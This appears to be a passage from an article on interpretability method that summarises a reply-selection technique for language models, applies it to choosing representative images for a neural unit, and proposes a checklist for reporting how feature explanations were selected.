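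Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, choose among a model's replies without using a score. They measure how many words, word pairs and word triples any two replies share, then repeatedly divide the replies into two groups and keep the larger until no clear division remains. They choose the reply in the last group that is most similar to the others. With 16 replies to each mathematics problem, this raised accuracy from 71.0% to 78.0% for one model and from 38.8% to 49.3% for another. Choosing by a reward model did better, at 82.0% and 63.0%, so this method is most useful when no good score is available.

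A researcher could apply the same procedure to a unit's top hundred photographs and show the one most like the rest. That should remove the lighthouse's glare. It would not remove the bird on the branch, because if 90 of the hundred photographs contain a bird, the one most like the rest would contain one too.

### What a report should state

Most of these methods take extra work, but a researcher can describe the selection at almost no cost. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a reporting checklist for descriptions of SAE features. For argmax explanations in general, readers need to know:

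- how many candidates the researcher scored, including those from earlier rounds and from settings that were tried and dropped
- where the candidates came from, and which filters, penalties or generators shaped them
- how the scores were distributed, with at least the median, the runner-up and the winner
- how many candidates tied for first place, and what broke the tie
- how well the explanation predicted scores on data that played no part in choosing it

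For the lighthouse unit, this information could fit in a caption: "This image had the highest peak activation of 50,000 holiday photographs. It scored 14.2, the runner-up scored 14.0, and the median was 0.3. Eight of the top ten images show red and white stripes, and one shows a lighthouse. In 200 other photographs, the unit responded more strongly to a striped object than to an unstriped one in 91% of pairs." These figures are invented, but a reader given similar real ones would know not to call the unit a lighthouse detector.
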